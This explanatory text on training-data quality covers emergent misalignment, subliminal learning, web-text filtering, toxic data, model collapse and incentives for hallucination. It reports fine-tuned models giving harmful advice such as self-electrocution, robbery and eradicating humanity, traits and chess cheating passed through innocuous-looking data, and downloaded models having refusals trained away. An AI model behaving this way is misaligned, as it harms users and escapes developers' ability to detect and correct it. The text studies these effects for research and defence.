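The errors discussed so far appear in a model's output in roughly the same form as in its training data. A model trained on the arthritis claim, for example, repeats it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a case in which the bad output had no obvious connection to the bad input. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's chatbot models, on 6,000 requests for help with programming, each paired with an answer whose code contained a security flaw that the answer did not mention.

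Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*. Most of the model's answers were still unremarkable. According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, and in 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance.

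Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), neither dataset produced the same effect. The educational set's code was as flawed as the original set's, so the difference had to come from the request.

One explanation is that the training examples are evidence about the kind of person who wrote them. Someone who slips security flaws into code for an unsuspecting customer is careless or malicious, while someone who writes the same code for a security class is doing what the class needs. If fine-tuning makes the model imitate the kind of person who would write the examples, its answers on other subjects will change too. All 6,000 examples then push the model toward the same behavior, even though each contains a different programming mistake. On this account,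 asking for the code as teaching material removes this effect without changing the code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found support for this explanation inside GPT-4o. They identified patterns of internal activity that became stronger after the harmful fine-tuning, including one associated with toxic characters. Strengthening that pattern in the original model made it give malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Nadaf ran a similar test on a smaller model and found that blocking a set of such patterns during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. But the block also prevented the model from learning the narrow task. A rival explanation is that the broad change is a by-product of the way training adjusts parameters, some of which affect many subjects at once. Domingues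 and colleagues regard the question as open, because researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data.

The effect also occurs outside code. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and the model became broadly misaligned each time. After training on bad car advice, it answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Correct advice on the same subjects did not have this effect. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than absurdly wrong advice, so looking only for the worst examples could miss harmful ones. About 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code.

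Some later results limit the conclusions one can draw. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight openly available models on thirteen datasets known to cause the effect, and found that matching sets of harmless answers to the same requests caused almost none of it. But they warn that published rates depend heavily on the questions, the grading model and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. Nadaf did not reproduce the difference between ordinary and educational requests in his model's answers. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. He worked alone and tested one fairly small model, but his results suggest that the educational request may not protect every model.

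Ordinary web text with harmful content does not seem to have the same effect either. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those most closely connected with the harmful patterns, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as requests and answers did. In that form, the content is an example of how the chatbot should talk, rather than of how a villain talks in a novel.

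Judging a training example by its surface can therefore remove harmless examples or keep harmful ones. A reviewer who reads only the code cannot tell Betley and colleagues' harmful set from their harmless one. A rule against insecure code would delete both sets, including the examples a security class needs, and a rule that accepts any code that runs would keep both. The reviewer has to read the request and the answer together and ask what sort of author would have given that answer to that person.

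### Traits that pass through filtered numbers

A programmer could have found the flaws in those requests and answers by reading them carefully, but Cloud and colleagues, also in 2025, described training data in which a careful reader finds nothing wrong. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Researchers give a *teacher* model a hidden instruction, such as "You love owls", and ask it to continue short lists of numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tune a *student*, which starts from the same base model as the teacher, on the remaining lists, without ever giving it the instruction about owls.

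Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that these students, when asked to name their favourite animal, chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before. Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning*. They also found that a teacher with emergent misalignment could pass it to a student through number lists, even after the researchers had removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

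The teacher and the student had to share a base model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that a love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Feng and colleagues describe one proposed mechanism that would explain this. Inside a model, the probabilities of different words and numbers are linked, so an instruction that makes "owl" more probable also makes the teacher write certain unrelated numbers slightly more often. Training the student to do the same then makes "owl" more probable in the student, if its links are the same. In a model with different links, training on those numbers would shift the probabilities in some other way.

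Researchers still dispute this mechanism, and the condition is less strict than it first seemed. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also cites work in which a trait passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of ordinary requests. Some of that transfer probably came from faint traces of the preference that the filters missed, which would make it an ordinary filtering failure.

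Inspecting the number lists does not reveal the trait, because no single list is wrong or mentions owls. For example, "654, 823, 571" is a valid continuation of a list of three-digit numbers. The trait lies in small shifts in how often certain numbers occur across thousands of lists, and those shifts mainly affect a model built like the teacher.

Gisler and colleagues made the test harder by using sentences instead of numbers. They told a small OpenAI model that it loved dolphins, had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, and used a second model to remove any paraphrase that changed the meaning. After training on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, a copy of the original model chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model without that instruction. Training on faithful paraphrases of sentences that insulted dolphins, including one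 that called them "vicious bullies", still raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. Eagles gave similar results, but the effect was small or uncertain for the other three animals tested. Models rather than people checked the paraphrases, so some may have changed the meaning slightly, but a reviewer who scored the insulting sentences for their attitude to dolphins would have expected them to lower the preference.

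Feng and colleagues found that a student acquired the teacher's preference more strongly as they added new number lists, whereas repeating a small set did not have the same effect. This would be expected if each list pushed the student faintly in the same direction, but Feng and colleagues suggest a more technical explanation, that more examples favour simpler solutions, which express the preference more strongly.

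The training method also mattered a great deal. When Feng and colleagues let training change all the parameters, a student that had seen 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher named the cat as its favourite animal only 3% of the time. When they restricted training to a very small adjustment, it did so 87% of the time. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites a further weakness, which is that a trait can disappear if the student's instructions during testing differ from those used in training.

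Dubiński and colleagues showed that skills and cheating can pass this way, as well as a preference for certain animals. One student trained on answers about other topics became better at counting letters in a text, and its accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another, trained on number lists, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games of computer chess, compared with 10.9% before. The students never matched their teachers. Gisler and colleagues suggest that developers record which model produced each piece of training data and test that model directly, since the trait may not be detectable in the data.

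### When errors cancel

Errors cancel when the right answer is more common than each wrong one, as it was for the ordinary seven. Only relevant examples count, so billions of clean documents make no difference if none of them contains the attacker's phrase.

Errors that share a direction are dangerous, but enough labels can sometimes overcome them. If 18% of people had labelled the ambiguous seven as "1" and 19% as "7", it would have taken about 15,000 labels to put "7" ahead of "1" with 98% confidence.

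The errors also have to be independent, because copies of one mistake are not separate votes. If 1,000 web pages take their answer from ten originals, they are worth only ten labels, and with so few a wrong answer can easily win by luck. The book that credited George Fuechsel with "garbage in, garbage out" may have been a copy of this kind. A weak connection between many sources is costly too. If the errors in any two of *n* labels have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging the labels removes chance variation only as well as averaging

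*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, a million labels are worth about 100.

A researcher can apply this test to handwritten digits or the capital of Australia by counting the answers in the data. Counting doesn't work for the insecure code or the number lists, because those datasets contain no answers to the questions the model later got wrong, such as those about owls in the case of the number lists. To find such an effect, someone has to think to ask the trained model about the right subject.

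## Filtered web text and text written by models

Nobody can count the right and wrong answers on the web, so companies filter pretraining text by general signs of quality. Filtering helps a lot when a company has more text than it has the computing power to train on. The benefit shrinks as models grow and training gets longer, and in one set of experiments the larger models did best with no filter. Text written by other models is a separate problem, because its mistakes share a source and can build up from one generation of models to the next.

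### How a filter pipeline works

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, published a complete filter pipeline along with the text it produced. They started with everything that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had collected before 2023. Once software had extracted the text from the page code, the 200 billion documents came to 240 trillion tokens. The main steps after that are:

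1. A language rule scores each page for how likely it is to be English and drops those with low scores.
2. A repetition rule drops pages that repeat too many of their own lines, paragraphs or phrases.
3. A stop-word rule drops pages with fewer than two occurrences of common words such as "the", "of" and "that". Ordinary English prose passes easily, but a list of part numbers doesn't.
4. Another program removes near-copies of pages and paragraphs it has already seen.
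5. A quality classifier scores the remaining documents, and the pipeline keeps the top 10%.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) uses a random sample from the same pool to measure how much text these steps leave.

| Filter | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| Language rule alone | 28.2% |
| Repetition rule alone | 45.3% |
| Stop-word rule alone | 50.4% |
| All the rules together, with several similar ones | 13% |
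| The rules, removal of duplicates and the classifier | 2.1% |

The pipeline kept 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the full pool, as a dataset called DCLM-Baseline. The share in the table is slightly higher, possibly because a small sample contains fewer duplicates. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) cites estimates that 3% to 14% of the tokens in web crawls recur in nearly identical form in other documents.

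The classifier is a simple program that looks at words and pairs of neighbouring words. Li, Fang and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages that had passed the earlier rules. The other half were examples of good text, taken from a collection of instructions with model answers and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. A page gets a high score if its wording resembles the good examples. No step in the pipeline checks whether a page is true, so a clear, friendly page that wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia could pass.

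To compare datasets fairly, the team trained the same model in the same way on each one. Their main score averages 22 tests, with 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect result. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 36.9 after training on RefinedWeb, the best of four existing public datasets, and 41.0 after training on text selected by the new classifier. The gain came mostly from the choice of good examples used to train the classifier, since selecting text that resembled Wikipedia led to a score of only 35.7. Filtering less strictly, by keeping the top 20% of documents instead of the top 10%, lowered the score from 41.0 to 38.7.

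These results don't match most people's idea of good text. In tests on a smaller model, adding Wikipedia, books and scientific papers improved the weaker web datasets but made DCLM-Baseline slightly worse. Li, Fang and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in choosing training text. They called text good if it raised test scores. Wu notes that researchers have no agreed definition of data quality.

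A 7-billion-parameter model trained for longer on DCLM-Baseline, with some code and mathematics added, correctly answered 64% of the questions on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but used 6.6 times as much computation in training. Leaked exam questions probably don't explain the result, since a model trained on the data with matching questions removed did no worse.

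### Trading quality against quantity

Researchers usually measure pretraining by its *loss*. For each token in a test text, they take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and they average these values over the text. A lower loss is better. A loss of 3.37, for instance, means the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 1 in 29.

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added data quality to a standard formula for predicting the loss:

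*L* = *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B*/(*D*<sup>*β*</sup> *Q*<sup>*γ*</sup>) + *E*.

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of model parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *Q* is data quality, which ranges from just above 0 to 1. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. *A*, *B*, *α*, *β* and *γ* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. With perfect data *Q* is 1, and the formula reduces to the standard one.

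To estimate the constants, the team trained small language models on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of web text. They damaged up to half of the samples by replacing half the tokens in each with random ones, and defined *Q* as the share of samples left undamaged. The best fit gave *β* = 0.396 and *γ* = 0.401.

These numbers show how much extra data is needed to make up for lower quality. If *Q* falls by half, *D* must grow by a factor of 2<sup>*γ*/*β*</sup>, or about 2.02, to keep the loss the same. Training on ten billion tokens with half the samples damaged therefore gives about the same loss as training on five billion clean ones. Deleting the damaged half would also leave five billion clean tokens, so the damaged samples had almost no net effect on the loss.

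In the same team's second experiment, on translation from English to German, halving the quality required only 1.6 times as many sentence pairs, so a damaged pair was still worth about a quarter of a clean one. The effective amount of data is *D* *Q*<sup>*γ*/*β*</sup>, so it falls more slowly than quality only if *γ*/*β* is below 1. This ratio is 0.69 for translation and 1.01 for language modelling. Subramanyam and colleagues conclude from *γ* < 1 that the effective amount falls more slowly than quality in both tasks, but the ratios support this only for translation.

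Whether a filter helps depends on how much text the developer can train on. Suppose a developer has 20 billion tokens, half of them damaged. If they can train on only 10 billion, deleting the damaged half first doubles the amount of clean text used in training. If they can train on all 20 billion, deleting the damaged half saves money but doesn't improve the model. Li, Fang and colleagues were in the first situation in their 7-billion-parameter comparison. They had a pool of 7.85 trillion tokens and trained on 138 billion, so they could discard 98% of the pool and still have enough.

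The formula predicts that bad data raises the loss of small and large models by the same amount, because *N* and *Q* are in separate terms. Subramanyam and colleagues used only one model size for each task, so they could not test this prediction.

### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri and colleagues did vary the size of the model, and the prediction failed. They wanted to know how good a model could get from a given dataset with no limit on the cost of training. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the 240-trillion-token pool and used them to train models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, repeating the same text many times. Their main measure was the average loss on three collections: cleaned web text, educational web pages, and educational-style text written by a model.

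The comparison on the 670-million-token sample included the unfiltered text and the five filtered versions in the table above. For the smallest model, training on unfiltered text gave a higher loss than training on any of the rule-based versions, and the gap showed no sign of closing. From 330 million parameters upward, unfiltered text gave a higher loss than the filtered versions at first, but a lower loss than all five after enough training. Larger models reached this point sooner. The lowest loss in the comparison, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text.

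The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, far too few for a large model, so the comparison may have been unfair to it. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, more than the rules alone had left from the sample. The unfiltered text still gave better results in the end.

They then added two kinds of obvious junk. One was documents made from 10,000 invented "words", each three to eight random letters long. The other was real web pages with the words in random order. In the most extreme case, they added eight times as much shuffled text as there was ordinary text.

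Random strings and shuffled pages both made the smallest model worse. The harm from random strings shrank as the models grew. At 330 million parameters, every shuffled mixture except the most extreme gave better results than the clean sample after about 11 billion tokens of training, and the loss for the extreme mixture was still falling when training stopped. Shuffled pages contain some information, since "Paris" and "France" still occur near each other when a sentence about the French capital is scrambled. A larger model has enough capacity to learn this in addition to normal text, but a small one doesn't.

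#### The extrapolation to the whole web

The amount of training needed before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text rises quickly with the size of the pool. For a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook rule-filtered text after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through 2 billion tokens, and ten through 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes, and for an 80-million-parameter model, unfiltered text never overtook filtered text on the largest sample.

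Mohri and colleagues extended these trends to the full 240 trillion tokens, first assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and then assuming four passes through the data. Under both assumptions, they estimated that unfiltered text would begin to outperform filtered text at about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations. They put the largest current pretraining runs at around 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10<sup>29</sup> by 2030. At 10<sup>30</sup> operations, the first assumption implies a model of about 17 trillion parameters trained on the whole pool about forty times, and the second implies a model of about 170 trillion parameters.

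The two estimates agree, but they are based on the same experiments, and the largest pool in those experiments was 24,000 times smaller than the pool in the prediction. The figure is better read as a sign that the crossover is far off than as a forecast of when it will come.

#### Where bad text would still do harm

Mohri and colleagues' theory of their results also predicts when those results should not hold. They consider a very simple network with capacity *r*, trained on data from several unrelated tasks whose inputs never resemble one another. If *r* is at least the number of tasks, the network can learn all of them without interference. If *r* is smaller, it keeps only what accounts for most of the variation in the data. For a dataset with one useful task and a larger amount of junk, a network with room for one task would learn the junk, while a network with room for two would learn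 both, so the junk would do no harm.

This works only if the model can tell junk from good text using the input. It can't do that at the first word of a document, before it has seen any context, and the models trained on shuffled pages lost their advantage there. It also can't do that when a false statement looks exactly like a true one. Mohri and colleagues expect a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough to learn the wrong capital. Planted documents are another case where the model can't tell junk from good text.

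A second piece of their theory covers false statements. It treats the model's answer as a vote among similar training examples, much like the vote among labels for a handwritten digit. Let *p* be the correct answer's share of the vote. If a filter keeps a share *a* of the correct examples and a share *b* of the wrong ones, the correct answer's share becomes

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

A filter raises the share of correct examples only if it keeps a smaller fraction of the wrong examples than of the correct ones. Suppose 90% of the examples are correct. A filter that keeps 60% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones raises the share to about 95%. But if a popular myth tends to appear in better prose than its correction, a style filter might keep 1% of the correct examples and 2% of the wrong ones, and the share would fall to about 82%.

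The case for leaving the web unfiltered depends on how often web pages are wrong. Mohri and colleagues looked for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the right answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages per question supported the right answer and 0.23 contradicted it. The ratio of supporting to contradicting pages was even higher in astronomy, biology and world religions. These results are encouraging, but they deliberately chose subjects with rare keywords. People are more likely to repeat a misconception about cracking their knuckles than one about medical genetics, so the ratio could be much worse for questions like those in TruthfulQA.

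The main results have other limits too. The samples were small, so the large models had to reread them, and a company with plenty of fresh text may never have to do this. Mohri and colleagues mainly measured loss. They also used three easy question-answering tests, which showed roughly the same pattern with much more noise. But they cite work in which a quality classifier improved test scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text, so the choice of measure could affect which dataset ranks highest. They did no post-training, and a low loss doesn't show that a chatbot built on the model would be truthful or safe.

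### Toxic and dangerous text

Post-training can change which pretraining text is worth having. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, varying its share of the total from 0% to 25%. They scored the toxicity of the models' writing from 0 to 100, before and after several kinds of correction.

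| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred and rejected replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the other model, as "garbage in, garbage out" suggests. With each correction in the table, it was less toxic. The advantage was largest with *steering*, in which a program shifts the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity as the model generates text.

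Strong steering makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. It raised the loss of the model trained with 4chan text from 2.62 to 3.23, so the fairest comparison is between settings with similar side effects. Weak steering lowered this model's toxicity to 16.3, with a loss of 2.65. The clean model did worse on both measures even under strong steering, with a toxicity of 19.8 and a loss of 2.88.

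Li, Chen and colleagues think that a model that has seen little toxic text represents toxicity in a pattern that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so suppressing the pattern damages those ideas too. In support of this, simple classifiers detected toxic text slightly more accurately from the internal activity of the 4chan-trained model than from that of the clean model. Toxicity after steering was lowest with about 10% 4chan text and rose again with more, though it stayed below that of the clean model. The experiment covers one small model, one forum and one automatic toxicity score, so the 10% figure is unlikely to apply elsewhere.

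*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models misbehaved less often when their pretraining text left out discussions of AI. Adding made-up documents about misbehaving AI systems, at about 1% of the text, raised the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 51% on one set of questions. Adding a similar amount of text about AI systems behaving well reduced the rate much more than filtering did, so the researchers suggest that developers focus more on adding good examples than on finding every bad one.

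*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data makes safeguards harder to remove from models whose parameters anyone can download. Someone who downloads a model can train away its refusals, but if the model never learned the dangerous material, that person would also have to supply it.

These findings are compatible with those of Li, Chen and colleagues. Text from 4chan helped because the developers wanted the model to recognise insults well enough to avoid them, and they controlled the later correction. Someone who wants a model to lack certain knowledge, or who expects strangers to undo the correction, has good reason to remove the relevant text. The quality of a piece of text therefore depends on the model's purpose and what happens to it after pretraining. It also depends on the budget, since the same shuffled page can harm a small model and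 help a large one.

### When models learn from models

A growing share of the web is text that models wrote, and later models will train on it. *Model collapse* is the progressive loss of quality that occurs when each generation of models learns from the output of the one before. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the best-known study, in which Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that rare events disappeared from the models' output and its range narrowed, and they called the damage irreversible.

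A small calculation shows how this can happen. It starts with 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each round replaces them with 100 new numbers drawn from a bell curve that has the mean and variance of the old ones.

Each estimate of the variance is correct on average, but it is typically about 14% too high or too low. These errors multiply from one generation to the next. A rise of 14% followed by a fall of 14% gives 1.14 × 0.86 = 0.98 over two generations, so the variance in a typical run shrinks by about 1% per generation. The standard deviation will typically be about 0.6 after 100 generations and about 0.08 after 500. The mean also drifts by about a tenth of the current standard deviation each generation, with no tendency to return to its original value.

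When models train on text written by earlier models, rare words, unusual opinions and little-known facts disappear first. If a fact occurs in one document in 1,000, a sample of 100 documents will miss it about 90% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample has no evidence of the fact. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse mainly to this gradual loss of information about the original data. Later models can't recover that information from model output alone, because of the data-processing inequality.

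Bigger samples slow the process. With a million numbers instead of 100, the same shrinkage would take 10,000 times as many generations. But language models also make mistakes that a bigger sample doesn't reduce. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations if training includes too little fresh human data.

#### Keeping the old data

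The calculation above discards all earlier data at each generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that most earlier studies made much the same assumption, although the web keeps many old pages when new ones appear. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. In one version of the experiment, the next model trained only on the new stories, and in the other it trained on all the stories so far.

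When the new stories replaced the old, the loss on the original kind of story rose with each generation, and the writing became garbled. When the stories accumulated, the loss stayed level or fell. The larger amount of data only partly explains this, because the models still got worse, though more slowly, when the team replaced the old stories with an ever larger set of new ones. The original stories, which were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rather than people, had to stay in the training data. Sampling the stories at a low temperature, which had helped the chess models, made the decline under replacement faster.

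For a simpler kind of model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, the team could calculate the result exactly. Let *e* be the error of the first model, trained on real data. If each generation replaces the data, the error after *n* generations is *n* × *e*. If the data accumulate, it is

*e* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds *e* × π²/6, or about 1.64 *e*. The reason is that the newest batch makes up only 1/*n* of the data, so its new noise shifts the fit by only 1/*n* as much, and the error depends on the square of that shift. After 100 generations, replacement multiplies the first model's error by 100, and accumulation multiplies it by about 1.63.

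In this example, accumulation keeps the error from growing without limit, but the error still ends up higher than at the start. The developer would have done better to train on the real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes the same drawback, citing work in which models trained on accumulated data performed worse than a model trained only on real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also found that accumulation slowed the decline of a model that generated pictures of faces but did not stop it. The later pictures still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared.

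#### The disagreement that remains

Published results still seem to contradict one another. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that collapse is unavoidable when model output fully replaces real data, but not when even 1% real data is kept. *Context Collapse* describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% model-written data can stop a model from improving. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites both this result and another study in which the error levelled off.

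Much of the conflict comes from different uses of the word "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model series collapses if its error grows without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the word for a model that does significantly worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. A series whose error levels off at a poor value has collapsed only in the second sense. The result for 0.1% is instead about whether more data continues to help. Systematic errors in a fixed share of the data would eventually stop the improvement, whether the model's performance was by then very good or bad.

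Developers differ in how far they can control the mixture. *SynthSentry*, a September 2026 paper on detecting model-written text, notes that the known remedies assume developers run the whole cycle themselves, know which model wrote the text, or have labels for it. This is realistic for a company that generates its own training examples. Such a company can also keep only output that has passed a check, as *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) does with verified answers. Someone who downloads text from the web usually has none of these advantages.

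Old collections of web text are therefore worth keeping. The pool that Li, Fang and colleagues assembled ends before 2023, and Mohri and colleagues expect it to contain little model-written text. Mohri and colleagues don't determine whether the larger amount in newer crawls will be harmful, so their case for unfiltered text applies to a web still written mostly by people.

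## Errors that better training data would not remove

A language model would still make false statements even if its training text contained none. Any finite collection of text leaves some facts out, and a model that imitates the text closely guesses at the missing facts. Most tests of language models reward this guessing. Even a model that has learned the right answer may give a wrong one if the prompt contains something false.

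### Why error-free text still produces errors

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang made this argument in their 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and revised it for *Nature* the following year. They assumed that every statement in the training text was true, and compared two tasks. One is generating a valid statement, and the other is sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. A language model can do both, because it gives every statement a probability. To use it as a sorter, accept the statements whose probability is above some cut-off and reject the rest. In the *Nature* version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that for any language model

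err ≥ 2 × err<sub>iiv</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

- *V* is the set of plausible statements that are valid, *E* is the set of plausible statements that are false, and |*V*| and |*E*| are the sizes of these sets.
- err is the probability that a statement the model generates is false.
- err<sub>iiv</sub> (for "is it valid") is the share of statements the model sorts wrongly, with a cut-off of 1/|*E*|. Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training text, and half are random picks from *E*.
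- *δ* is a measure of poor calibration. It is the difference between two probabilities: that a statement generated by the model is above the cut-off, and that a statement from the training source is.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 people, and the source mentions their birthdays equally often. There are 1,000 true statements of the form "this person was born on that date" and 364,000 false ones. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays. It mentions everyone equally often and picks a random date for each of the other 200 people. Those people come up 20% of the time, and the date is wrong in 364 cases out of 365, so the model's error rate is 19.9%.

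The inequality gives almost the same number. Each of the 800 true statements the model has learned has a probability of 1/1,000, above the cut-off of 1/364,000. Every statement about the other 200 people has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the cut-off. The model therefore rejects 20% of the true statements and accepts no false ones, so err<sub>iiv</sub> is 10%. Since |*V*|/|*E*| is 0.3% and *δ* is zero, err is at least 19.7%. In the earlier notation for the three claims, *q*<sub>in</sub> is 1 and *q*<sub>out</sub> is about 0.8, so good input does not guarantee good output.

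The model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" for the 200 people. But if the training text always gives a date, all of the model's output would be above the cut-off, compared with only 80% of the training text. That would make *δ* 20%, and the inequality would no longer require any errors. Pretraining works against this solution, because whenever *δ* is not zero, a small rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the loss.

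Kalai and colleagues regard these errors as inevitable only for models that have had only pretraining, because post-training doesn't have to preserve calibration. A system that answers from a database and outputs "I don't know" for everything else never makes anything up. Adding "I don't know" to the pretraining text is not enough to prevent the errors, however, and their proofs cover text that already contains it. People who write "I don't know" are reporting gaps in their own knowledge, which may differ from the model's gaps.

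### Facts that appear only once

A method devised by Alan Turing estimates how often further text would mention facts that a collection leaves out, even though nobody can list those facts. The chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. Suppose a training set mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those are the only mention of a person's birthday. About 20% of further mentions would then be of people whose birthdays are not in the set.

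Kalai and colleagues use this share, the *singleton rate* (sr), to set a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where *N* is the number of training examples and *w* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). They summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the formula guarantees 18%. With one million it guarantees less than 8%, and with 10,000 it guarantees nothing. The errors also need not be about the birthdays that appeared once, which the model may have memorised. Those birthdays only indicate how many others are missing.

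Filtering the training text can make this problem worse. If a filter discards 98% of the pages in a web crawl, and its choices are unrelated to a particular fact that appears on 20 of them, that fact has about a two in three chance of disappearing completely.

The result extends a theorem from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover prompts or "I don't know" answers. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in simulations and found that errors rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen only once in training. When they gave extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, the model became less well calibrated and its errors fell by half in some cases, which the inequality allows.

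Invented book and article titles are among the best-known chatbot errors, but they don't fit the explanation that models err on facts that appear only once in the training data. People usually mention a publication in several places, so few titles should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model's design, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Letter counting is a clearer case of an error caused by design. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one. The model processes text as tokens, such as "EEP", rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts reliably.

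### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's guess at a birthday has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and declining earns none. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

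On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it made more than three times as many errors. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini scored lower on the original test because it declined to answer many questions, not because it was less able to answer them correctly.

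Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question and taking points off for errors. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points and declining scores zero, then answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above *t*. With *t* at 75%, an error loses three points, so answering gains 0.2 points on average at 80% confidence and loses 0.2 at 70%.

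Four models were given a simple check to find out which methods each kind of scoring would favour. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The table shows the results without a stated scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
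|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
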